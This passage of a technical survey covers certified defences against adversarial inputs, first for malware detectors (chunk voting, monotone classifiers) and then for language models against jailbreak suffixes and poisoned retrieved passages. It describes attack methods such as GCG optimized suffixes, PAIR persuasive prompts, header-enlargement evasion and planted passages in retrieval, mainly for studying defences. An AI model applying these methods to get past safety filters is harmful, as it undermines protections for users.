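At $\eta = 10\%$, the attacker must add more than nine times the file's size. But a harmless program would also trigger an alarm as soon as a tenth of its chunks looked suspicious. For any fixed $\eta$ above zero, the certificate covers only a finite amount of added content. Removing that limit requires a detector whose suspicion score cannot fall when someone adds content.

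### DRSM: a fixed number of windows

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers*, developed a similar defence, which they later named DRSM. It pads shorter files with zeros and truncates longer ones so that every file is two megabytes long. It then divides each file into 4 to 24 equal windows, and a version of MalConv labels each window.

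Because the input length is fixed, a payload appended to a short file replaces zeros that were already part of the input. The number of votes stays the same, so the append is a patch, and the $2\Delta$ condition covers it without a separate theorem. However, each window the payload touches can reduce the margin by two votes instead of one.

The bound on touched windows does not apply to content added near the front of a file. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who can add or modify bytes in one contiguous part of the file, and they include an attack that enlarges the header at the start of the program. Enlarging the header shifts everything after it while DRSM's windows stay at fixed positions, so the contents of all the windows can change.

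In their tests on 200 malicious files that each model had detected, this header attack succeeded on 98% of files against undefended MalConv and 78% against DRSM with eight windows. The eight-window model had a certificate for two touched windows on 42% of all the files it classified correctly. If that certificate covered this attack, at most 22% of the detected malware could have it, so malware would have to be certified much less often than harmless files. With 16 or more windows, the attack succeeded on at most 2% of files.

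The table gives DRSM's results on the test set. With two touched windows, a malicious verdict needs a lead of at least four votes, which corresponds to the share in the fourth column. The last column gives certified accuracy against a patch of 200,000 bytes, which touches two to four windows depending on their size:

| Windows | Clean accuracy | Certified, two windows touched | Votes needed | Certified, 200,000-byte patch |
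|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 100% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 75% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 67% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 63% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 60% | 47.1% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 58% | 45.1% |

Undefended MalConv had 98.6% clean accuracy. Saha and colleagues attribute the decline to window size, because a smaller window is less likely to contain enough signs of malware for a stable prediction. The third column improves with each increase in the number of windows, but it compares attacks of different sizes. A limit of two touched windows covers patches of up to 500,000 bytes with 4 windows, but only about 83,000 bytes with 24. For a fixed patch size of 200,000 bytes, the model with 20 windows is best. The paper's text reports 37% to 64% for this patch size, but its detailed results on the test files imply 12% to 47%.

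Saha and colleagues also ran eight attacks that use knowledge of the network. The append attack, with a 10,000-byte payload, succeeded on 82.5% of files against undefended MalConv, 7% with eight windows and 1% with 12 or more. A payload of this size touches at most two windows, so it can change at most two votes. Another attack, also limited to 10,000 bytes, wrote into the unused gaps between sections, which can lie in several windows, and succeeded on 25.5% of files with eight windows. An attack that moves pieces of code throughout the program lies outside the threat model, but its success rate still fell from 89.5% to 35.5% with eight windows and 1% with 20.

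### Why the two sets of figures cannot be ranked

With 20 windows, DRSM certified 52.7% of files when two windows were touched, which requires 60% of the votes. In the scheme of Gibert and colleagues, a patch covering 10% of a file also requires about 60% of the votes, and MalConv reached 93.5%. Smaller chunks may explain some of the 41-point gap, but differences between the two tests could account for much of it.

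Gibert and colleagues used BODMAS files of up to one megabyte, while Saha and colleagues gathered harmless programs themselves from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET. A MalConv model they had trained on two other collections misclassified 12.2% of these programs as malware, although its accuracy on one of those two collections was 98.9%.

The attack sizes are also on different scales. Gibert and colleagues measure a payload as a share of each file, while Saha and colleagues measure it in bytes of a two-megabyte input. A patch of 83,000 bytes is 4% of that input but 28% of a 300,000-byte file. A file of that size fills only four of 24 windows, and the other 20 contain only zeros. Counting votes from the empty windows pushes all short files towards the same verdict, but if those votes are excluded, a short file rarely has enough votes for a safe lead.

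Window size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In an earlier version of their work, Saha and colleagues used 10,000-byte windows and reported 99.4% clean and 62.3% certified accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of any of the six later models, whose windows are at least eight times as large.

Ponte and colleagues trained both kinds of voting on the same data, about 600,000 Windows programs. One version uses chunks of a fixed size and the other a fixed number of chunks, as in DRSM. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and a robustness score, which averages the detection rate over attacks of increasing size. Both run from 0 to 1:

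| Network | F1: undefended | F1: fixed size | F1: fixed number | Robustness: undefended | Robustness: fixed size | Robustness: fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| AvastConv | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

On the same data, the two ways of cutting the file differ by at most 0.02 in F1 and 0.06 in robustness. This suggests that the data and the way of measuring attacks account for most of the 41 points, but the evidence is not conclusive because Ponte and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy.

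Voting lowered the robustness score of MalConv and BBDnn. The score includes attacks that add megabytes of content, far more than many files contain, and a majority vote has no guarantee at that size. Ponte and colleagues similarly attribute the drop to the GAMMA attack, which fills many chunks with material from legitimate programs, so that those chunks outvote the rest. They tested the voting detectors with files optimized against other models, so an attack optimized against the voting detectors themselves might do better. BBDnn scores high without a defence because it reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, and much of the added content lies beyond them.

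## Monotone classifiers: added content cannot lower suspicion

A majority vote over chunks loses its guarantee once the payload is about as long as the file. In a monotone classifier, added content can raise the suspicion score but never lower it, so a malicious verdict holds for a payload of any size.

### The proof

Let $\phi(P)$ be the list of feature values that a detector extracts from a program $P$, such as which library functions it uses. Let $s$ be the suspicion score, and suppose the detector reports malware when $s$ is at least $\tau$. For two lists, $u \le v$ means that no entry of $u$ is larger than the matching entry of $v$. The guarantee needs two conditions:

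- Adding content never lowers a feature, so $\phi(P) \le \phi(P')$ whenever $P'$ is $P$ with added content.
- The score never falls when features rise, so $u \le v$ implies $s(u) \le s(v)$.

If the detector flags $P$, then for every such $P'$

$$s(\phi(P')) \;\ge\; s(\phi(P)) \;\ge\; \tau.$$

The guarantee holds for a payload of any size. One run of the detector certifies any malicious file it catches, with no sampling error. The guarantee also helps when the defender sees only the attacked file. If the detector calls that file harmless, it would have called the original harmless too, so the added content did not cause the miss.

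Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove this for any set of changes that can only raise feature values. They also argue the converse, that every robust detector is a monotone one applied to suitably transformed features. Their proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, but their definition requires only that the verdict stays malicious, so with a threshold of 0.5 the score could drop from 0.9 to 0.8. The converse does hold for the yes-or-no verdict, but it doesn't help find good features.

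### Features that can only rise

Proportions and averages break the first condition. Suppose 2,000 of a file's 10,000 bytes have a suspicious value. Appending 10,000 other bytes leaves the count at 2,000 but lowers the share from 20% to 10%. Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone models on EMBER, a standard feature set that includes such proportions. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. A monotone network withstood all eight on 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. On 40 features they chose because attackers cannot easily lower them, the monotone models withstood every attack.

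In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) sorted an existing detector's features by how easily an attacker could change them. A malware author can import extra library functions without using them, but removing one that the program needs is difficult. Incer and colleagues therefore kept imports and most file and registry operations, and dropped features that an attacker can turn on or off, such as the IP addresses a program contacts.

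Other features became monotone when they were redefined. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the feature equals 1 when the signature is missing. A program can load a library function while running instead of listing it in advance, so one feature covers both methods.

The guarantee depends on how accurate these judgements are. Microsoft reports that several malware families carry trusted certificates, in many cases because the attackers got them by impersonating legitimate companies.

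Removing or rewriting content can lower the score. An attacker can evade the detector by finding another way to do what a suspicious function did, or by compressing or encrypting the whole program, unless the detector treats that as suspicious. The detector built by Incer and colleagues does, using a feature that records whether a program uses any such packing tool. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, replacing calls to `CreateFile` with calls to `CreateFileEx` lowers one count and raises another, but a feature that sums the two stays the same.

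### Non-negative weights in a network

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, build the second condition into a network by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. In a linear detector with score $w \cdot x + b$, non-negative features and $w \ge 0$, adding a feature cannot lower the score. Training pushes the weights of features typical of harmless files to zero, and those features then affect only the threshold $b$.

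MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, keeps only each filter's highest response over the whole file. Appending content adds positions where a filter can respond, so this maximum cannot fall. If all later weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, the final score cannot fall either.

Fleshman and colleagues appended optimized sections to 1,000 malicious files. Ordinary MalConv then missed 95.4% of them, while the non-negative version missed 0.6%. The non-negative version's misses came from padding. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special symbol, and the network had learned to treat that symbol as slightly malicious, probably because malware in the training set was smaller on average. Appended bytes lowered the score by replacing some of the padding. Random bytes worked as well as optimized ones. Fixing the symbol's internal representation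 at zero would remove the effect.

Insertion near the front of a file is harder to cover because it can have two effects that the proof does not address. MalConv reads consecutive windows of 500 bytes, so inserted content can shift the original bytes into different windows and change the filters' responses. It can also push malicious bytes past the detector's length limit, which is about two megabytes for MalConv.

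Weights must be non-negative in every layer that could reverse the effect of an added feature. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this on Android apps with a network that takes a list of features as input. An attacker who knew the model could get all the malware it had caught past it when only the output layer had non-negative weights, but no attack succeeded when every layer had them. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which classifies programs by their functions and the calls between them, likewise found that both parts of its network needed the constraint.

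### Why a two-output softmax undoes the constraint

Many networks end with one output per class, here $v_m$ for malicious and $v_b$ for benign, and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_m = \frac{e^{v_m}}{e^{v_m}+e^{v_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_m-v_b)}}.$$

The probability of malware depends only on the difference $v_m - v_b$. With non-negative weights, added content cannot lower $v_m$, but it can raise $v_b$. If $v_m = 3$ and $v_b = 1$, the probability is 88%. A payload that raises $v_b$ to 5 without changing $v_m$ reduces it to 12%.

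Requiring non-negative weights in a softmax output layer does not restrict what the network can predict. Suppose a hidden neuron has weight −2 towards "malicious" and 1 towards "benign". Adding 2 to both gives 0 and 3, which are non-negative, and leaves every prediction unchanged. Any pair of weights can be shifted this way. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof by Chorowski and Zurada that non-negative softmax networks have equivalent unconstrained forms. Fleshman and colleagues' malware detector has a single output, so the argument for monotonicity holds for it.

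This may explain why attackers have evaded some non-negative versions of MalConv by appending content. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* included a non-negative MalConv with the same structure as the ordinary one. Ceschin's *Shallow Security* describes the ordinary model as having a softmax output for each class. If the non-negative model had the same two outputs, it had no guarantee against appended content.

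In the DRSM study, Saha and colleagues also found that non-negative MalConv did badly against attacks that only query the model. They describe MalConv as ending in a softmax and the non-negative defence as a constraint on its last layer. Either detail could explain the evasions, but they did not test the cause.

### Training a detector to satisfy a stated property

Another approach is to specify the required behaviour and train the network until a verifier can prove that it complies. Yizheng Chen and colleagues did this for PDF files in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019). A PDF is a tree of objects, and the branches under its root hold things like its pages and the action to take when the file is opened. Their insertion property requires that a malicious PDF still be classified as malicious after an attacker inserts any content under one branch of the root. That branch can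 take any shape, so the number of possible insertions grows exponentially with the number of objects it can hold.

A second property covers deleting all or part of one branch, even where that would break the malware. A monotone detector cannot promise this.

The guarantee covers only a small number of branches, whereas monotonicity allows any amount of added content. The PDF study keeps the number small to limit false alarms, which had risen drastically in earlier attempts to retrain detectors on attacked files. The proof also applies to individual malicious PDFs, so each new file needs its own check. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) instead trains classifiers to satisfy properties, including monotonicity, for every possible input.

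### Flagging a file for one suspicious chunk

Chunk voting becomes monotone if the detector flags a file whenever any one chunk looks malicious. Adding new chunks cannot remove the malicious one, provided that the original chunks keep their contents. The same rule can be applied to language models by checking versions of a prompt with pieces erased and flagging the prompt if any version looks harmful.

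The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a harmless file has 2,000 chunks, about a megabyte at 512 bytes each, and the base classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another. The probability that at least one chunk triggers an alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86.5\%.$$

A majority vote would need 1,000 wrong chunks to be wrong itself, and since the average is two, the probability of that is about $10^{-2400}$. To keep false alarms at 1% of files this size, the one-chunk rule needs a base classifier that errs on only one chunk in 200,000.

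Requiring a fixed number of suspicious chunks is still monotone, because added content cannot reduce the count:

| Rule for flagging a file | False alarms on a harmless file of 2,000 chunks | Payload that defeats the rule if all 2,000 chunks of a malicious file look malicious |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 suspicious chunk | 86.5% | none |
| At least 8 suspicious chunks | 0.11% | none |
| At least half of all chunks | about $10^{-2400}$ | 2,001 benign chunks |

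A high enough count also protects against changes to existing chunks. If adding a section changes two header chunks, the count falls by at most two, so ten suspicious chunks are enough to certify detection under the rule that requires eight.

A fixed count works only for a limited range of file sizes. A harmless file of 20,000 chunks would have 20 false alarms on average, so the rule of eight would flag it more than 99.9% of the time. The rule would always miss malware with fewer than eight suspicious chunks.

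Real errors are not independent. If false alarms cluster in a few unusual programs, the calculation overestimates how many harmless files will contain one, but it also overestimates how well the majority rule will perform. An error rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve for a classifier trained on chunks that carry the label of their whole file, as in the chunk-voting detectors.

### The price in accuracy

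A monotone detector cannot use evidence of harmlessness that an attacker could add, and it usually loses accuracy as a result:

| Detector and measure | Ordinary | Monotone or non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues: malware detected at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues: accuracy of MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues: accuracy of a spam filter on 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% |
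| Fleshman and colleagues: accuracy of a spam filter on 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Saha and colleagues: accuracy of MalConv | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| Gimenez and colleagues: ranking quality of boosted decision trees on 40 features | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues: F1 score on Android apps | 48.1% | 38.4% |

Ranking quality is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

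The 88.4% that Saha and colleagues report may not show how much monotonicity itself lowers performance. If they constrained only a two-output last layer, the network could represent everything that ordinary MalConv can, and the ten-point loss would come from difficulty in training. The network scored about the same, 88.6%, on its own training files. The loss that Fleshman and colleagues measured for MalConv came mainly from missed malware, as the share of malware detected fell from 97.2% to 88.8% while precision hardly changed.

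Part of the loss is unavoidable. If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector that flags the malicious program must flag the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues calculate that this problem affects 32% of Android malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000, and 3% when it uses every feature.

The MalSets detector therefore has no fixed list of features. A general text model turns each feature's name into a vector, a small network processes each vector separately, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position across these outputs. Adding features cannot lower those maxima, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. MalSets' F1 score was 20% lower than that of the same design without this constraint. The F1 scores of three other monotone detectors were 23%, 37% and 65% lower than those of their ordinary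 versions.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining every month. They tried five attacks, each of which added as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None evaded a monotone detector, but the strongest attack evaded most of the ordinary detectors almost every time. When the attacker modified every malicious app and the modified apps entered the retraining data, the monotone detector MalSets kept its F1 score of 38.4%, while its unconstrained version fell from 48.1% to between 30% and 37%.

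Results on Windows programs are less favourable. Gimenez and colleagues prefer an ordinary random forest, a vote over many decision trees, on their 40 features. It had a ranking quality of 94.6% and withstood all eight attacks on 98.5% of the files, but it has no certificate, and each attack had only 60 seconds per file. They also propose ERDALT, which learns from example attacks to combine fragile features into ones that attacks do not lower, then feeds these to a monotone network. On EMBER, ERDALT had a ranking quality of 93.0% and withstood all the attacks on 96.0% of files. Its guarantee would hold only if the training examples included every change an attacker can make.

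A defender can also run both kinds of detector and flag a file if either one does. Incer and colleagues combined a monotone detector that caught 56% of malware with an ordinary one that caught 69%. Together they caught 73% with a false alarm rate of about 1%, close to the 74% caught by the best ordinary detector. The 56% are still guaranteed to be caught if an attacker adds content, but an attacker may be able to evade detection for the other 17%.

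Microsoft began using monotone models alongside its ordinary ones in late 2018. The monotone models detect less malware overall, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models missed.

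## Certificates for text inserted into prompts and retrieved documents

Flagging an input if any piece of it looks suspicious also gives certificates for language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can add text that makes a model comply. The resulting prompt is called a jailbreak. Attackers can also plant text in documents that a model reads to answer someone else's question.

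### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) puts a safety filter in front of the language model, which can be any classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe. Its method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on every version with up to $d$ tokens erased, where a token is a word or part of a word. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

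The proof takes three steps:

1. Let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let an attacker add a payload of at most $d$ tokens to make $P'$.
2. One of the versions of $P'$ has exactly the payload erased, so it is $P$ itself.
3. The filter flags $P$, so erase-and-check flags $P'$.

The argument certifies exactly the harmful prompts that the filter flags on their own, so the certified rate equals the filter's detection rate on clean harmful prompts, whatever the payload contains. The true detection rate under attack may be higher, because the filter may also flag other versions of the prompt.

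Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test requests, though a true rate of 97.5% is still plausible with so few requests. Without erase-and-check, an optimized suffix of 12 tokens lowered the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. Erase-and-check with $d \ge 12$ is guaranteed to catch all of those prompts.

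The certificate covers only added tokens. An attacker who rewords the request has written a new harmful prompt, and the guarantee then depends on whether the filter recognizes the new wording.

### The number of checks, and false alarms

The certified rate does not fall as $d$ grows, but the number of filter runs rises. For a received prompt of $n$ tokens, the counts are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter runs | $n = 36$, $d = 20$ | $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 1{,}000$ |
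|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d + 1$ | 21 | 1,001 |
| One block anywhere | $1 + dn - d(d-1)/2$ | 531 | 9.5 million |
| Scattered tokens | $\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$ | 55 billion | a number with over 1,400 digits |

The first example is a typical AdvBench request of 16 tokens with a 20-token payload, and the second is a long document. With several inserted blocks, the count is roughly the count for one block raised to the power of the number of blocks.

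Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, as with chunks of a program file. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless version, it would flag 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and 41% with 531. Erasing words can also change a prompt's meaning. "How do I steal the show at a wedding?" is harmless, but erasing its last words leaves "How do I steal".

Kumar and colleagues therefore trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled as safe. They did not do the same for harmful prompts, because part of a harmful request may be harmless. On 120 safe prompts, the results were:

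| Threat model | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts labelled safe | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

A rate of 98.3% means two false alarms in 120 safe prompts. Llama 2, without this training, labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly when the check covered suffixes of up to 20 tokens. It did worse when the check covered inserted blocks, which Kumar and colleagues tested only up to 12 erased tokens. The safe prompts were an easy test, since they were written by ChatGPT, averaged 14 tokens and covered topics such as supply and demand. Harmless questions about crime or poisons would probably cause more false alarms.

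A majority vote over the same versions would cause fewer false alarms but certify much less. Kumar and colleagues prove that with $d = 20$, a vote can certify a suffix of at most 10 tokens. If the filter flags only $s$ versions of the clean prompt, the limit is $s - 1$ tokens. For short requests $s$ is small, because erasing tokens from the end soon removes the harmful part. CERT-ED, which votes over copies with randomly deleted words, had median certified radii of only two to eight words.

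Checking a random 30% of the versions still detected over 90% of prompts with optimized suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The sample includes the exact original request only 30% of the time, so most detections must come from versions that are nearly the same. This shortcut has no certificate, because an attacker could look for a payload that hides the request in those versions too.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption behind its guarantee

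*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) runs the language model on $N$ copies of the prompt, each with a share $q$ of its characters randomly altered. A judge program classifies each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the responses in the majority.

The method relies on the fragility of suffixes built by GCG, an automated attack that optimizes a string of characters against the model. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Replacing 10% of the characters in the suffixes reduced both rates below 1%.

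The guarantee turns this observation into an assumption. Let $G$ be the request and $S$ a suffix that makes the model comply. The suffix is $k$-unstable if, for every string $S'$ of the same length,

$$\text{the prompt } G\,S' \text{ fails as a jailbreak} \iff d_H(S, S') \ge k,$$

where $d_H$ is the Hamming distance. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces $M$ of them in each copy. Let $H$ be the number of replaced characters that fall in the suffix. Apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character, a copy fails as a jailbreak with probability $\theta = \Pr[H \ge k]$, where

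$$\Pr[H = i] = \binom{M}{i}\binom{m-M}{m_S-i} \Big/ \binom{m}{m_S}.$$

The defence succeeds if at least half of the $N$ copies fail, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\theta^t(1-\theta)^{N-t}.$$

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters changes $M = 16$ of them. If changing $k = 8$ suffix characters is enough to break the attack, each copy breaks it with probability $\theta$ of about 78%, and ten copies stop it with a probability of about 99%. If the suffix still works after 16 changes, no copy can change enough of it, and the guaranteed probability is zero.

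SmoothLLM's guarantee starts from the attacked prompt and assumes that small changes break the attack, whereas a certificate for images or files holds for every attack of a given size. The guarantee therefore does not cover a suffix that survives small changes, even if it is no longer than the original. Taken literally, the definition of this assumption also fails whenever a second, quite different suffix of the same length works for the same request.

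Tests with a different kind of attack suggest that the assumption is unsafe. PAIR uses a language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary language, which still make sense with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to SmoothLLM by optimizing against a stand-in for the defence, but the resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. SmoothLLM also reduces accuracy on harmless questions. Altering 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%.

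Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success falls steadily as more characters change but does not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve is $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which levels off at about 1.3%. They therefore relax the assumption, calling a suffix $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if an altered prompt still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. The lower bound on $\theta$ is then $(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[H \ge k]$.

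In the paper's worked example, an organization accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, reads $k = 6$ off the curve and uses ten copies to stop an attack with at least 95% probability. By the paper's formula, three copies would be enough.

However, the definition concerns one suffix, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from success rates averaged over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of alterations, in which case voting would stop nearly all attacks. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes survive almost any alteration, and voting would not stop those, however many copies it used. The estimates also come from only two attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters, so they give no bound for a new attack.

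Smoothing can give a prompt a worst-case certificate without any such assumption, but the radius is very small. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens of the user's text and take a vote over the resulting answers. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 substituted tokens with 70% of tokens visible. Their proof requires the winning answer to lead by more than $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the probability that all changed tokens are hidden. The theorem has a misprint and gives this threshold as $1 - 2\rho$.

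With 70% of tokens visible, $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. The lead can never exceed 1, so the method certifies nothing at this setting. Even the misprinted condition would certify at most seven changed tokens with the sample of 100,000 copies. Certifying 20 changed tokens in a 100-token prompt would require leaving at most three tokens visible.

### One answer per retrieved passage

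Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents or the web and give the language model the best-matching passages along with the question. If the model reads all the passages together, one planted passage can determine the whole answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model generate a separate answer from each of the $k$ retrieved passages and then combines the answers. An attacker who plants $k'$ passages controls at most $k'$ of the separate answers.

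For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers from each passage by majority vote. Inserting $k'$ planted passages pushes the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones off the list, so the certifier counts only the votes from the remaining $k - k'$ clean passages. The answer is certified if it leads by more than $k'$ votes, because the planted passages can add at most $k'$ votes to a rival. For example, with ten passages, one of them planted, a vote of 5 to 3 among the nine clean passages is certified. An attacker who can rewrite existing passages can also take votes from the winner, so the lead over all $k$ votes must exceed $2k'$, as for an image patch.

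The certifier works from the clean passages and needs the correct answer to score the result, so the certified figures measure the method on test questions and do not certify a user's live search.

### What counts as the same answer

A vote requires a rule for when two answers agree. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings with the same meaning. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify a score instead of a string. If $M(r, a)$ scores a response $r$ against a reference answer $a$, the system is $\tau$-robust on a question if

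$$M(r', a) \ge \tau$$

for every response $r'$ that the attacker can cause. For short answers, $M$ is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For long texts, a language model gives a mark from 0 to 100. The guarantee is only as meaningful as this score. A response that contains the right answer followed by a false statement still scores 1.

RobustRAG has two ways to limit the possible responses. The first extracts the keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that occur in enough answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. Some keywords occur often enough to be kept whatever the planted passages contain, and others are too rare to be kept even with the planted passages' help. The certifier runs the model on every combination of the remaining keywords and takes the lowest score.

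In the short-answer tests, a keyword was kept only if it occurred in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that was fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so a word that occurs only in a single planted answer is always discarded. But if only four clean passages yield an answer and the planted passage yields a fifth, the threshold drops to one and the planted word is kept. The published certification procedure tries only words from the clean answers, so it would miss this case. Unless the software excludes this case, some of the certified figures for short answers are too high.

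The second method combines the answers while the model is writing. For each next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when reading each passage separately. A single passage can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1, so $k'$ planted passages cannot change which token scores higher if the gap is larger than $k'$. If the gap between the top two tokens is below a chosen threshold, the method uses the token that the model would write with no passages. The certifier follows every sequence of tokens that the attacker could cause, and gives no certificate if the attacker could force an arbitrary token at any step.

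These are the results for the model Mistral-7B with ten passages, one of them planted. The last column shows the model's score without any retrieval:

| Task | How the answers are combined | Clean | Certified | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% |
| News questions, short answer | Keywords | 71.0% | 38.0% | 8.0% |
| News questions, short answer | Token by token | 62.0% | 37.0% | 8.0% |
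| Natural Questions, short answer | Keywords | 61.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | Token by token | 62.0% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | Token by token | 63.4 | 51.2 | 59.4 |

A model that retrieves nothing is immune to planted passages, so its score is a baseline for certified defenses. With RobustRAG, Mistral's certified scores are below this baseline on biographies and on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. RobustRAG still gives better answers than the model alone when there is no attack. Llama 2 does worse than Mistral without retrieval, and its certified score on Natural Questions was up to 36%, compared with 10% without retrieval.

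Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are planted. Measured accuracy under attack was much higher than certified accuracy. With injected instructions in one passage, the keyword method still answered 72% of the news questions correctly. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary retrieval.

For long texts, there can be more than a thousand possible responses, and in a few experiments Xiang and colleagues scored only a random 100 of them. The lowest score in a sample may be higher than the true minimum, so those experiments' figures are estimates, not certificates. The biography figures in the table do not come from such a sample.

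Certifying generated text token by token is hard because each token affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns attacks on training data, therefore separates two guarantees: stability, meaning that the attacker cannot change a token, and validity, meaning that the attacker cannot make the output fall within a harmful set. Validity allows harmless rewording but requires someone to define the harmful set in advance.

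### Passages that contradict each other

RobustRAG's final answer loses much of the detail in the passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with one answer per passage, but uses the answers only to select passages. A second model tests every pair of answers for contradictions. ReliabilityRAG then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked passages, and gives the whole set to the language model.

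If the second model makes no errors, the largest set is exactly the clean passages whenever fewer than half of the passages are planted. Under the main theorem, which allows errors and up to $k/5$ planted passages, the chance of choosing a planted passage shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows if the error rates are low enough.

With $m$ clean passages, the probability that the model wrongly labels two of them as contradictory must be below $1/(2m)$. This limit is 6.25% for ten passages with two planted, and 1.25% for 50 passages with ten planted. The model that Shen and colleagues use has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests also include other kinds of judgement, so the comparison is rough.

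The theorem also assumes that the model usually detects a contradiction between a clean answer and a planted one. An attacker can search for wording that the model misjudges, so this guarantee, like SmoothLLM's, depends on how the attack behaves.

Shen and colleagues report better measured results than RobustRAG's keyword method, especially for long texts. With Llama 3.2 3B, their method's biographies scored 73 without an attack and 71 with instructions injected into the top-ranked passage. RobustRAG's biographies scored 56 and 53 under the same conditions.

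Other methods are meant to keep planted passages from being retrieved. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) analyses a baseline that represents each document by many combinations of its fragments. If $\Delta$ is the share of combinations that contain a poisoned fragment, the baseline keeps $n_a$ planted documents out of the results when $\Delta < 1/(n_a + 1)$, under a simplifying assumption about how the poisoned combinations rank. The formula for $\Delta$ is the same as in randomized ablation of pixels.

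### Injected instructions

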